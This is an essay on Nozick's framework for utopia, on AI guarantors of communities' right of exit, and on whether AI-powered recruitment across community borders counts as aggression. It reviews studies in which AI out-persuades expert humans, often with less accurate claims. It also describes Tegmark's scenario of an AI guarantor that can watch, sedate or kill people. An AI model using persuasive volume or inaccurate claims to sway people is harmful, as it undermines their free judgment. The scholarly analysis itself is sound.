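# When Persuading and Recruiting Across Community Borders Counts as Aggression

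## Many communities under one peacekeeping authority

The framework for utopia is a proposal in political philosophy for a world of many self-governing communities, each with its own way of life, under a few common rules. People may found communities, join any that will admit them, and leave when they like. An authority above the communities stops them from attacking one another and otherwise mostly leaves them alone. The American philosopher Robert Nozick set out the scheme in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and writers on advanced artificial intelligence have since taken it up as a way for groups with incompatible values to share a world. Nozick lets communities persuade one another's members to join them. He was writing about human persuaders, and the permission looks different if a machine can persuade better than any person.

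### Nozick's framework

Nozick spends the first two parts of the book defending a minimal state, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. He concedes that such a state seems "pale and feeble" beside the hopes of utopian writers. In the last part, he argues that taking the utopian tradition seriously and following it through leads to something very like the minimal state.

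Nozick names Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Moses, Hugh Hefner, the Buddha and some thirty others, and invites the reader to describe the one society that would suit them all. He finds it incredible that such a society exists, and concludes that utopia "will consist of utopias". He also argues that no society can have every good thing at once, and that people will disagree about which goods to give up. Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, he adds, nobody knows enough to design it by thought alone. Instead of design he proposes what he calls a filter, which starts with many candidates and throws out the failures. In the framework, residents do the filtering by trying communities and leaving or amending the ones they dislike, and communities that cannot keep their members shrink. In *How to understand the concept of liberal utopia*, Bader (2026) draws out the implied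 test that a community counts as satisfactory only if its members stay in it freely.

Nozick bases the real-world scheme on an idealised model in which you can imagine a world with any inhabitants you like, but each of them can also imagine a world and move to it. Some worlds will empty out. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. Nozick gives a necessary condition for this: a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own. If it did, that group would secede. This condition is related to the core in economics, the set of allocations that no coalition can improve on by going its own way. You therefore cannot be an absolute monarch who exploits everyone else, because they would leave and found the same world without you. Nozick calls a world that some inhabitants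 may not leave an "east-berlin".

In Nozick's model, you could imagine a world of people whose strongest wish is to live as your slaves. No other world could tempt them to leave, so competition between worlds would not help them. Nozick closes this loophole by forbidding you to describe the inhabitants so that it follows, either logically or by some causal route you know about, that they most want to live in your world. His example of a causal route is operant conditioning, the training of behaviour by reward and punishment. In the model, staying therefore counts as a free choice only if the world's creator has not knowingly manufactured the wish to stay.

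Nozick lists four ways in which the actual world falls short of the model. People cannot create the companions they want. Communities impinge on one another, which leads to foreign relations, self-defence and disputes. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes effort and money. Some communities will also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. The list omits the deliberate shaping of other people's wants, although he had just taken care to exclude it from the model. Perhaps he thought the omission harmless, since nobody in 1974 had a reliable way to do this to strangers at a distance.

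The communities need not be liberal. Nozick expects that many will restrict sexual behaviour or the books that circulate, and that a small communist community may refuse to let any resident opt out of equal sharing. In his view, a government could not legitimately impose such rules on a nation, but people may bind themselves to them by joining a community. The only dependable remedy for a resident who comes to hate the rules is to leave, so the arrangement depends heavily on an enforceable right of exit.

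### The guarantor and its tasks

Somebody has to enforce that right, along with the rest of the common rules. Guarantor is a convenient name for whoever or whatever does so. Nozick speaks of a "central authority" and gives it these tasks:

- It prevents communities from invading others or seizing their people or assets.
- It settles, "in some reasonable fashion", conflicts between communities that they cannot settle peacefully themselves.
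- It enforces each individual's right to leave a community.

Nozick offers the last of these only as an example of further work for the authority, and he immediately sees problems with it. A community may have paid for someone's education on the explicit agreement that they would use their skills at home. Someone else who wants to leave may have family obligations, or may have committed an offence for which the community wants to punish them. It is also unclear how much property people may take with them. Children are a harder case, because the authority must somehow ensure that they learn what other communities exist. Nozick says that the principles will be complicated and does not try to supply them.

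Nozick says even less about the guarantor itself. He declines to investigate its best form, which he thinks should remain open to improvement, and allows that there may be no central authority at all. He also sets aside the problem of controlling a body strong enough to do the job, saying he has nothing to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* nonetheless reads the framework as having definite content. On this reading, it enforces the same norms of personal freedom, property and contract as the minimal state, except where people have given up those rights by joining a community, and it protects both the communities' independence and their freedom to recruit.

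Nozick sorts the likely inhabitants of such a world by what they want for everybody else:

| Kind of utopian | What they want | Attitude to the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Imperialistic | Everyone in one pattern of community, by force if necessary | Opposed, so long as anyone disagrees with them |
| Missionary | Everyone in one pattern of community, by persuasion only | Supportive, but with no special admiration for the diversity it allows |
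| Existential | Their own pattern to exist and be viable, for those who want it | Wholehearted support |

Missionaries, like imperialists, want everyone to adopt one way of life, and differ only in using persuasion rather than force. Nozick expects missionaries to support the framework because they regard fully voluntary adherence as crucial. He treats the line between missionaries and imperialists as clear, and it mostly is when missionaries rely on human preachers and pamphlets.

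One reason to exclude the imperialists is that coercion violates people's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reason relies on the moral arguments for liberty in the earlier parts of Nozick's book, and he wanted this part to stand without them. On his behalf, it suggests arguing instead that nobody knows which communities are best, that the framework is a procedure for finding out, and that forced membership doesn't help with this. The choice between these reasons matters little for how to treat an invading army, but it could matter a lot for how to treat an overwhelmingly persuasive missionary, who arguably violates nobody's rights but may damage the search for good communities about as badly as the army would.

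### Archipelago, a version with a stronger authority

The best-known later version is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In it, a wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservatives set up islands where only wholesome films may be shown. Followers of Ayn Rand set up islands with no business regulation, and some people who badly want to lose weight set up one where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge. Most colonies have a charter stating their ideals and admit people who agree with it.

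A united government, UniGov, stands over the islands and has more duties than Nozick's authority. Every community contributes to its military, whose main job is to crush invasions. UniGov also uses this force against harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions that threaten other islands. It protects communities from media they do not want and requires every child to take a class about the other islands. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and if the home community uses the slightest coercion to keep them, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". The capital admits anybody. People who use one island's expensive schools and then move away to avoid its taxes may have to keep paying, possibly to UniGov so that refugees do not fund the places they fled.

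Alexander notes the resemblance to Nozick and describes UniGov as a government that does very little beyond its work with children and taxes. This description seems to understate UniGov's role. UniGov also decides which broadcasts may cross a border, which is not on Nozick's list of state functions and is the kind of work that a rule against certain forms of persuasion would require.

### Why an AI might hold the post

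Nozick and Alexander both wrote about communities of humans with roughly human powers. Recent interest in their schemes comes from people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill complains that large companies are racing to build such systems while almost nobody has described the society that should follow. He advises aiming for a state of affairs that keeps many futures open rather than for one ideal society, since past generations were confident about their ideals and wrong. A framework of many communities is an obvious candidate for such a state. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) goes further and calls Nozick's scheme arguably the closest thing to a consensus about what a good society after advanced AI would look like. That judgment is about a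 fairly small circle of writers on AI, progress and effective altruism, not the public.

The main argument for making an AI the guarantor is that humans may be too weak for the job. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an Effective Altruism Forum survey of such proposals, calls enforcing exit rights a major unsolved problem, because some communities or their AI systems may be vastly more capable than whoever must restrain them. A council of human officials could do little about a community whose AI systems can outthink it. If anything could restrain such a community, it would probably be another AI of similar ability. According to the survey, protecting the right of exit against everyone also requires a top layer of enforcement that nobody can exit.

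In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark had already sketched a scenario in which a benevolent superintelligence divides the Earth into sectors, including a knowledge sector, a hedonistic sector and many religious ones. It enforces each sector's local rules as well as universal ones, which include bans on harming people, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. People who break a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment. Children in every sector learn that they are free to move. Enforcement is close to perfect because everyone wears a device through which the AI can watch, sedate or kill them. Some inhabitants would like more say over their society but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Ramsahoye prefers a variation on UniGov in which AI agents represent the various cultures in a kind of parliament, though this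 is more a suggestion than a design. Both are thought experiments, but they show that the question Nozick put aside, who controls the guarantor, gets harder when the guarantor is more intelligent than everyone it governs.

### What the guarantor may stop

A guarantor of either kind needs to know what it is supposed to prevent, and everyday language blurs the difference between interference and aggression. Here, interference means any unwelcome effect of one community on another. Aggression means conduct toward another community or its members that the guarantor may stop by force, so calling something aggression already passes judgment on it. An armed raid is aggression on any account. A community that keeps attracting its neighbour's young people is interfering with that neighbour, but Nozick thinks this gives the neighbour no ground for complaint. In his idealised model, drawing away members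 is the only way one association can affect another, and it is allowed.

Alexander explains why it is risky to broaden what counts as harm. Under a strict principle of harm, a government may act against violence and theft and almost nothing else. A loose principle also covers indirect harms, such as tobacco billboards that lead more people to get cancer. He finds the strict principle hard to accept because such effects are real. But under the loose one, each faction can present whatever it dislikes as a harm and demand a ban, which restarts the old fights over who may control whom. A peacekeeping authority that counted every damaging influence as aggression would have to settle those fights for the whole planet.

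Persuasion and recruitment can also occur separately. Persuasion is getting people to believe or do something by communicating with them, and much of it has nothing to do with membership, as when one community persuades another to sign a treaty or buy its goods. Recruitment is trying to get another community's members to move to one's own or adopt its way of life. It often works by persuasion, but Nozick's communities also recruit by setting what he calls an "alluring example", and in his model they bid for members by offering better terms.

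Tegmark gives an early hint of how persuasion might defeat the purpose of a rule that everyone obeys in another of his scenarios, where humans live in their own zones, protected by property rights that the superintelligent machines respect. The machines could still acquire much of the land by persuading people to sell it. Where a zone forbids such sales, they could entice its residents to campaign to change the law.

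The same thing can happen to a community's membership. Suppose that two communities of 9,000 people live side by side under a guarantor. One of them uses an AI recruiter to send every resident of the other a personal letter, written with a good understanding of what that person regrets and hopes for. The letters contain no threats and no false statements. Within a year, 3,000 people have moved. Those who remain can no longer staff the school or fill the choir, and they ask the guarantor to stop the letters. The recruiting community replies that it has done only what missionaries have always done. The people who moved say that they are happy and that nobody forced them, but they would say this whether the letters had simply told them about a better life or the recruiter could have talked them into nearly anything. No one has invaded or seized anything, and the right to leave has worked as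 intended. The guarantor must decide whether the letters are still a form of aggression that it should stop.

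## Why recruitment was first seen as fair competition

The community that sent the letters can defend itself with a general argument that recruitment is never aggression, whatever its effects:

1. Members are not the property of their community.
2. A person who accepts an invitation to leave is exercising a right of their own.
3. A community that loses something it had no right to keep may suffer badly, but nobody has wronged it.
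4. The guarantor may use force only against wrongs, so it may not use force against recruitment.

Accepting a right of exit means accepting that communities do not own people. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2001) describes an imagined society built on self-ownership, where groups have no right to keep members inside their borders and nobody has to send back a person who escapes and finds shelter elsewhere. Aggression in this society means starting or threatening physical violence against a person or their property, so a recruitment letter would not count.

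If people are free to leave a community for any reason, they are free to leave for a reason that someone else gave them, such as an invitation to join another community.

The claim that the community suffers no wrong is more contentious, because the loss can be severe. Nozick considers a case in which almost everyone wants to live in communist communities, so no other kind can survive. Someone who hates equal sharing then has to conform, but he has no right to the cooperation that would make another life feasible. The same reasoning seems to apply to people whose neighbours are leaving, since they have no right to the cooperation their way of life needs.

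A community may also complain that recruiters insult it. First Things' *Proselytizing for Tolerance* points out that trying to convert people implies that they believe or do something wrong. Nozick replies to such complaints that knowing about people who live differently may make you very unhappy, but those people do not thereby harm you or violate your rights. He says this about nations, whose citizens can mostly avoid the people who offend them. Members of what he calls a face-to-face community cannot, and he allows such communities much more control over conduct. He asks whether villagers may ban offensive behaviour from their public streets, and admits that he cannot resolve the question. A missionary at the door or a personal letter falls somewhere in this unsettled area. A community may perhaps keep missionaries off its land, but it cannot treat their opinion of it as an injury.

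### Competition for members

Nozick has a further reason to permit recruitment, which is that the framework would work badly without it. In his idealised model, communities bid for members. If you want to join one, its existing members will admit you only if they are at least as well off with you as without you:

U(with you) ≥ U(without you)

Here U measures how well things go for the existing members, by their own standards. They will never give up more to get you than your presence is worth to them, and competition stops them from offering much less. Suppose a farming community would gain $60,000 a year from having a resident vet, and offers her $40,000. A second community that values her equally can offer $45,000 and still gain, and a third can beat that. The bidding stops near $60,000. Communities cannot collude to keep offers down, because in the model the vet can always imagine another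 bidder.

Nozick observes that communities competing for a member have the same structure as firms competing to employ someone. Each person ends up with their marginal contribution, which is what their presence adds for everyone else. He calls the argument intuitive and doesn't offer a formal proof. A community can still share everything equally if all its members accept that principle.

A community may also compete to keep a member who might leave. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat (2021) report an example from Kukathas in which an employer raises a worker's pay to discourage her from leaving. The raise makes leaving more costly for her, but the employer has done nothing illicit. If a community may likewise improve its offer to keep a member, it is hard to see why another community may not do the same to attract her.

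People in the model can imagine every alternative for themselves, so they don't need recruiters. In the actual world, recruiters spare people much of the work of finding out about other communities. A ban on recruitment would resemble an agreement among employers not to hire each other's staff. The worst communities would gain most from the ban, because their members are the most likely to accept a better offer.

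Filtering good communities from bad ones also depends on recruitment. Nozick says that each community "must win and hold the voluntary adherence of its members", and a new community has to recruit all of its members. He expects visionaries, crackpots, monks and libertines to devise ways of life and try to persuade others to join. Some of these communities will fail because too few people want what they offer, and Nozick does not suggest that anyone has wronged their founders.

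In *Subversive Innovation*, the libertarian writer Max Borders takes the comparison with business further. He argues that competition for members speeds up the discovery of good communities and forces each community to serve its members to survive. He would like founders to think of people as customers rather than citizens. But he also quotes a management consultant's rule that people switch systems when the *perceived* benefits of the alternative exceed those of the status quo, allowing for the perceived costs of switching. His own steps for winning people over list changing their perceptions separately from creating something valuable. This seems to be a weak point in the competition argument, because competition rewards whatever makes people join and stay. That will mostly be the quality of the community if people can judge offers tolerably well, but it may just be good salesmanship if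 they can't.

### Mill on the Mormons

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), had defended missionaries without using a model of a market. His example was the Mormons. A mob had killed their founder, and they had fled to a remote desert. Many people in Britain favoured sending an expedition against them because they practised polygamy, and one writer proposed a "civilizade". Mill detested polygamy, which he thought put half the community in chains. But he could not see what right outsiders had to use force, as long as the Mormons committed no aggression against other nations and allowed "perfect freedom of departure". He said critics could instead send missionaries to preach against the practice.

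Mill's two conditions closely resemble the guarantor's main tasks. He also had no objection to missionaries who aimed to end one of the community's central institutions, so by his standard a missionary may change the community.

Mill also considered persuasion in the other direction. If Mormon doctrines began to spread among the critics' own people, the critics could oppose them by any fair means, which did not include silencing the teachers. Some people feared that barbarism would revive and conquer civilisation. Mill answered that a civilisation which succumbed to barbarism after beating it must already have become degenerate, with nobody able or willing to defend it. He thought that the sooner such a civilisation ended, the better.

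When the preachers on each side have similar abilities, it is harsh but reasonable to infer that a way of life that keeps losing contests for recruits probably has something wrong with it. The inference fails if one side's preachers are vastly more able, since a sound way of life could then lose even though its preachers did their best.

Mill was almost as permissive about pressure on individuals. He thought people may advise and exhort an adult, and even force this on their attention, as long as the adult remains "the final judge". But he also thought some ways of injuring people deserve moral condemnation and, in grave cases, punishment, including "falsehood or duplicity" and "unfair or ungenerous use of advantages over them". The recruiter's letters contained no falsehoods, so the neighbouring community would have to complain about an unfair advantage. Mill does not say whether superior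 powers of persuasion could count as an unfair advantage.

### Kukathas on free association

Kukathas gives the position a modern defence in *The liberal archipelago* (2003), which makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2003) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that the title pictures society as a sea and its associations as islands. The society is liberal because people may create islands and move between them, even if life on most of the islands is illiberal. In *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, Fagan quotes Kukathas's description of a good society as one whose members are "free to associate with, and dissociate from whomever they wish".

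This defence does not depend on any special value in people examining their lives. Norton retells Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his locality but has family, friends, pride in his skills and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that such a man may have an interest in being insulated from challenges to his worldview, but he does not turn that interest into a right that others could enforce against missionaries. In the society his 2001 essay describes, outsiders may broadcast their message to a closed community without this counting as an attack, and the community is free to block the signal.

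Kukathas (1998), in *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, applies the same outlook to groups that disappear. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor had argued that liberals fail people such as the French-speaking Quebecois, who want their culture to survive for generations. Kukathas replies that nobody has a right to cultural survival. A group may break up, be absorbed by its neighbours or vanish, and none of this matters from a liberal standpoint, although it may matter enormously to the people concerned. They may try to preserve their culture, and the state should neither obstruct nor help them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* attributes a similar view to Nozick, that nothing illegitimate has happened if people's consensual choices break with their culture's traditions.

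Kukathas also has a practical reason for wanting the authorities to stay out. In 1993, two groups in Australia both claimed to be Macedonian, and their dispute escalated into violence when the government ruled on which identification it would officially recognise. The 2001 essay adds that any final court with power over every community will probably come under the influence of the most powerful ones. A guarantor that decided which recruiters were too successful would be an obvious target for such influence.

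He concedes to Taylor that no political arrangement is neutral in its results, and that a large culture will tend to absorb a small one. This matters to anyone who values the framework for its variety, because free association allows people to start new communities but does not guarantee that many different ones will last.

### The people left behind

People who neither receive nor want an invitation can lose at least as much as those who move or the community as a whole. In a community of 500, for example, 100 people might accept a recruiter's offer. Another 150 like living there only while it has at least 420 members, perhaps because a smaller population cannot support a secondary school. The other 250 are more attached to the place and would stay as long as at least 300 people remained.

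| Event | People who leave | Members remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Before recruitment | 0 | 500 |
| The recruits accept | 100 | 400 |
| Those who need at least 420 members go | 150 | 250 |
| Those who need at least 300 members go | 250 | 0 |

The community vanishes even though the recruiter persuaded only a fifth of its members. The final 250 would have been content in a community of 400, the number left after the recruits had gone. They lose their home because the middle group, whom the recruiter may never have contacted, reacted by leaving too. If the recruiter had persuaded 80 people, 420 would have remained and nobody else would have left, but one more recruit would have emptied the community. A hostile neighbour who knew these numbers could therefore destroy it by making 81 good offers, and under the argument from rights the guarantor could not intervene.

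In principle, the community could save itself by bidding for its members. Nozick notes that people benefit greatly from simply living among others, and at the threshold each person's presence is worth a great deal to everyone else. Suppose the 400 who want to stay would each pay $1,000 a year to keep the community going, and they need to retain only 20 of the 100 recruits. They could split the $400,000 among those 20 people, offering $20,000 each. In practice, they would have to learn the thresholds and collect the money before anyone left, while each hoped the others would pay. The other 80 recruits would presumably ask for $20,000 too. A real community could easily fail to make an offer that all 400 would have wanted it to make.

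Mill's principles are less definite about such a case than Nozick's. If a departing member had debts or dependants, *On Liberty* would allow society to hold them to those obligations. Mill asks society to put up with vaguer injuries for the sake of freedom, but he has in mind conduct that doesn't perceptibly hurt any identifiable person except the one who engages in it, and here the 400 people are identifiable. He says that once conduct damages the interests of others, society may discuss whether interfering would promote the general welfare. For Mill, then, whether the guarantor should interfere is open to discussion even if no rights were violated, though this doesn't show that it should.

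*Thinking About Groups* (2017), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, gives a more disturbing example of permissible acts that add up to a bad result. The members of a private association shun one family, then any white person who refuses to join in. The result could resemble apartheid and sustain itself indefinitely, even though everyone obeyed purely liberal rules. The example concerns exclusion, and it is worse than the collapse in one important respect, because its victims have no practical way out, while the 400 can found a new community or perhaps follow the recruits. But it shows that rightful acts can together leave people in a condition that no liberal would want. A defender of recruitment can accept this and say that the guarantor should help the victims, for instance with money or land, rather than use force against people who have wronged nobody.

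Nozick himself suggests that people protect themselves by contract. He recognises that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a poor answer to someone who has put down roots in a community that is changing around them. He considers letting the wider society require a community to compensate dissenters when it departs from some preferred structure, but decides this is unnecessary because people can write the same protection into their agreement with any community they join. The compensation could help pay for a move.

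An agreement among members works reasonably well when a community changes its own rules, but much less well against recruitment, because the outside recruiter never signed it and owes nothing under it. Courts do sometimes hold an outsider liable for inducing someone to break a contract, but a member who leaves on the agreed terms hasn't broken one. The members could agree that everyone gets a payment if the population falls below 420, but the money would have to come from the community, so the people left behind would be compensating one another. The members could instead charge a fee to anyone who leaves. This would bind the 100 recruits, who signed the agreement, but children born in the community never signed it. A rich recruiter could also pay the recruits' fees, and a very high fee would make the right of exit nearly useless to a poor member without such a sponsor.

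The collapse example therefore shows that recruitment can impose large losses on bystanders, which private contracts will often leave uncompensated. It does not refute the argument from rights. To call the recruiter an aggressor, the people left behind would have to claim that the other 100 owed it to them to stay, but people with a right of exit have no such duty.

### The assumption of free choice

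The argument is much weaker if the 100 recruits did not choose freely. Accepting an invitation exercises your right to leave only if the decision is yours. Someone who was tricked or conditioned into leaving has arguably been wronged, and the community can complain on their behalf without claiming to own them. The competition argument also assumes free choice, because people's moves are evidence about which communities are better only if they reflect those people's own judgment. Nozick secures this in his model by banning engineered wants, but the framework has no such rule.

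It is unclear how much freedom the argument requires. Kukathas requires very little. Baccarini and Perhat describe his example of Fatima, a wife and mother in a village who has accepted her role and wants to live nowhere else. Kukathas counts her as free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she does not know that she could. Baccarini and Perhat object that freedom to leave requires more than the absence of coercion. By Kukathas's standard, if Fatima stays freely without ever having thought about leaving, she presumably also leaves freely if a brilliant recruiting letter moves her to go before she has thought about it. Anyone who says the letter made her choice unfree needs a more demanding standard, and may then have to admit that many people who stay in their communities are not choosing freely either.

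A more demanding standard might consider how the recruiter gets the result. Andrew Jason Cohen (2007), in *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders*, holds that speech can be coercive but rational persuasion cannot, since you try to persuade someone rationally only if you respect them. This standard would clear a recruiter who gives people good reasons and leaves them to decide, but not necessarily one who finds out what each person regrets and writes to them about it on the evening when they feel worst, even if every sentence in the letter is true. Most human recruiters combine good reasons with some of this emotional targeting.

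When Mill recommended missionaries, he could assume that a community's own priests and teachers would be able to answer them, and that unpersuaded listeners could send them away. Under those conditions, it was sensible to treat a convert's decision as free unless there was evidence of force or fraud. By contrast, a recruiter who could persuade almost anyone to move would empty good communities about as easily as bad ones, and people's acceptance would be very weak evidence that they were better off or had really wanted to go.

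## How well AI persuades people now

In typed conversations with strangers about politics, AI systems already persuade people better than the best humans do. There is no sign yet that they could talk almost anyone into leaving home. People call both abilities superhuman persuasion, so it helps to separate three grades of it:

1. Expert-beating persuasion gets better results in a conversation than the best human persuaders get.
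2. Majority-converting persuasion wins over most of the people it targets.
3. Near-irresistible persuasion captures nearly anyone exposed to it.

Expert-beating persuasion only requires doing better than humans, who often do badly. If the best human recruiter wins over 4 people out of every 100 and an AI wins over 12, the AI is three times as good but still fails with 88. The other two grades depend on what share of people give in. Near-irresistible persuasion is especially demanding because it must also work on people who dislike the message from the start and people who would normally stop reading after a line.

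Any claim about an AI's grade of persuasive ability also has to specify an outcome, because an AI might change most people's views on rail fares but convert hardly anyone to a new religion.

A community can be in serious trouble even if a recruiter wins over only a minority of its members. In the earlier examples, winning over about 16% of the members was enough to empty one community, and winning over a third left another unable to staff its school.

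### Contests with expert humans

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people better than human experts comes from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting the data.

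Three of the experiments were about political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

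The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

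| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the best individuals seem to have been less persuasive than the AI. The highest estimate for any person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

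Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. This is the closest result to majority conversion. The difference is large, but "conversion" here may mean moving from 40 to 55 on a scale, and some people would presumably cross the midpoint after an unrelated conversation. The proposals were also policies, which are central to few people's lives.

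Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of them re-rated their opinions. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger, but many of the people who had changed their minds had probably returned to their earlier opinions.

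In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher than with the canvassers. When participants were offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

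These experiments establish fairly firmly that AI can persuade better than experts in this kind of conversation. But the participants had signed up for paid studies, and the persuaders were strangers to them. Hackenburg and colleagues allow that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than the humans they tested, as might someone the listener already knows and trusts. They also tested only text, and the software stopped humans from pasting in prepared answers. Nobody argued the other side, whereas a community facing a recruiter would have its own priests, teachers and friends, and perhaps its own AI, to answer back.

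### Facts, speed and accuracy

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

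The number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well across the groups of humans and versions of the AI (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and better than the number of *accurate* claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

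This is somewhat reassuring to anyone who fears an AI that knows how to play on people's emotions. It also makes a limit on speed an obvious rule to consider, and it leaves open whether overwhelming someone with facts is manipulation.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier and larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, points to the same conclusion. It tested 19 large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points to a typical effect of 8.5. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3). A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so the recruiter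 in the earlier example might do better to chat than to send letters.

In a follow-up with one model, GPT-4o, 36–42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. The 2026 experiments used different models and prompts, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into a single curve, but together they suggest that much of the effect fades within weeks and that the fading continues afterwards.

The *Science* project also found that the most persuasive models and instructions tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across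 the conditions they tested.

When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The AI's errors may therefore be a by-product of saying so much rather than the reason it persuades, in which case a rule against falsehood would do little to weaken a skilled recruiter. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only one model and the instruction raised that model's error rate by just 2.5 percentage points.

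Persuasive AI does not require an expensive system either. The team had a small, freely available model draft several replies and used a second model, trained to predict which would be most persuasive, to choose among them. The combination was at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both poor communities and malicious ones could probably afford an AI recruiter of that quality.

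Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cast some doubt on the importance of facts. They tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two experiments about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Instructing the models to use facts made no difference overall. It seemed to make Anthropic's Claude models more persuasive and OpenAI's GPT models considerably less so. They also found no link between citing sources and numbers and how much people changed their opinions, although they did not randomise how much each conversation relied on them. The volume of facts may explain the British results, but AI may also persuade in other ways.

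The same team compared AI with real campaign advertisements. On immigration, conversations with AI raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video advertisement. On the minimum wage, AI's effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's about 5.9, though the advertisement figure comes from an earlier study because a technical fault left the video blank. Claude was the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok generally the least. These results do not show that AI persuades better than human experts, because a clip of a minute or less is not the best that humans can do. The researchers also measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

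### Opinions that people hold more firmly

AI has had much less success with choices that people identify with strongly. In another December 2025 study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, chatbots argued for candidates in national elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by around 2–3 points out of 100 in an American experiment with more than 2,300 people, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits.

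Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that roughly 1 in 10 participants in Canada and Poland went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. In the United States, where the choice was between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, it was 1 in 25. These shifts are far from a majority, but they could easily decide a close election.

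In one trial, the chatbot was about half as persuasive when it was forbidden to use facts and evidence. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

Across these studies, AI persuasion has smaller effects when people's existing commitments are stronger. It changes many people's views on a British policy proposal or a ballot measure on psychedelics, but few people's choice between Trump and Harris. The studies differ in their models, countries and methods, so this comparison is rough. Still, it gives some reason to expect that an AI would have more difficulty changing someone's religion or home than their vote.

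### Getting people to listen

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation, but campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections had to find willing listeners. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of campaigns used AI agents to text voters, answer questions and sometimes try to change minds. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said its more than 3 million texts led to over 35,000 conversations, a rate of a little over 1%. Ace Parsi, a candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%.

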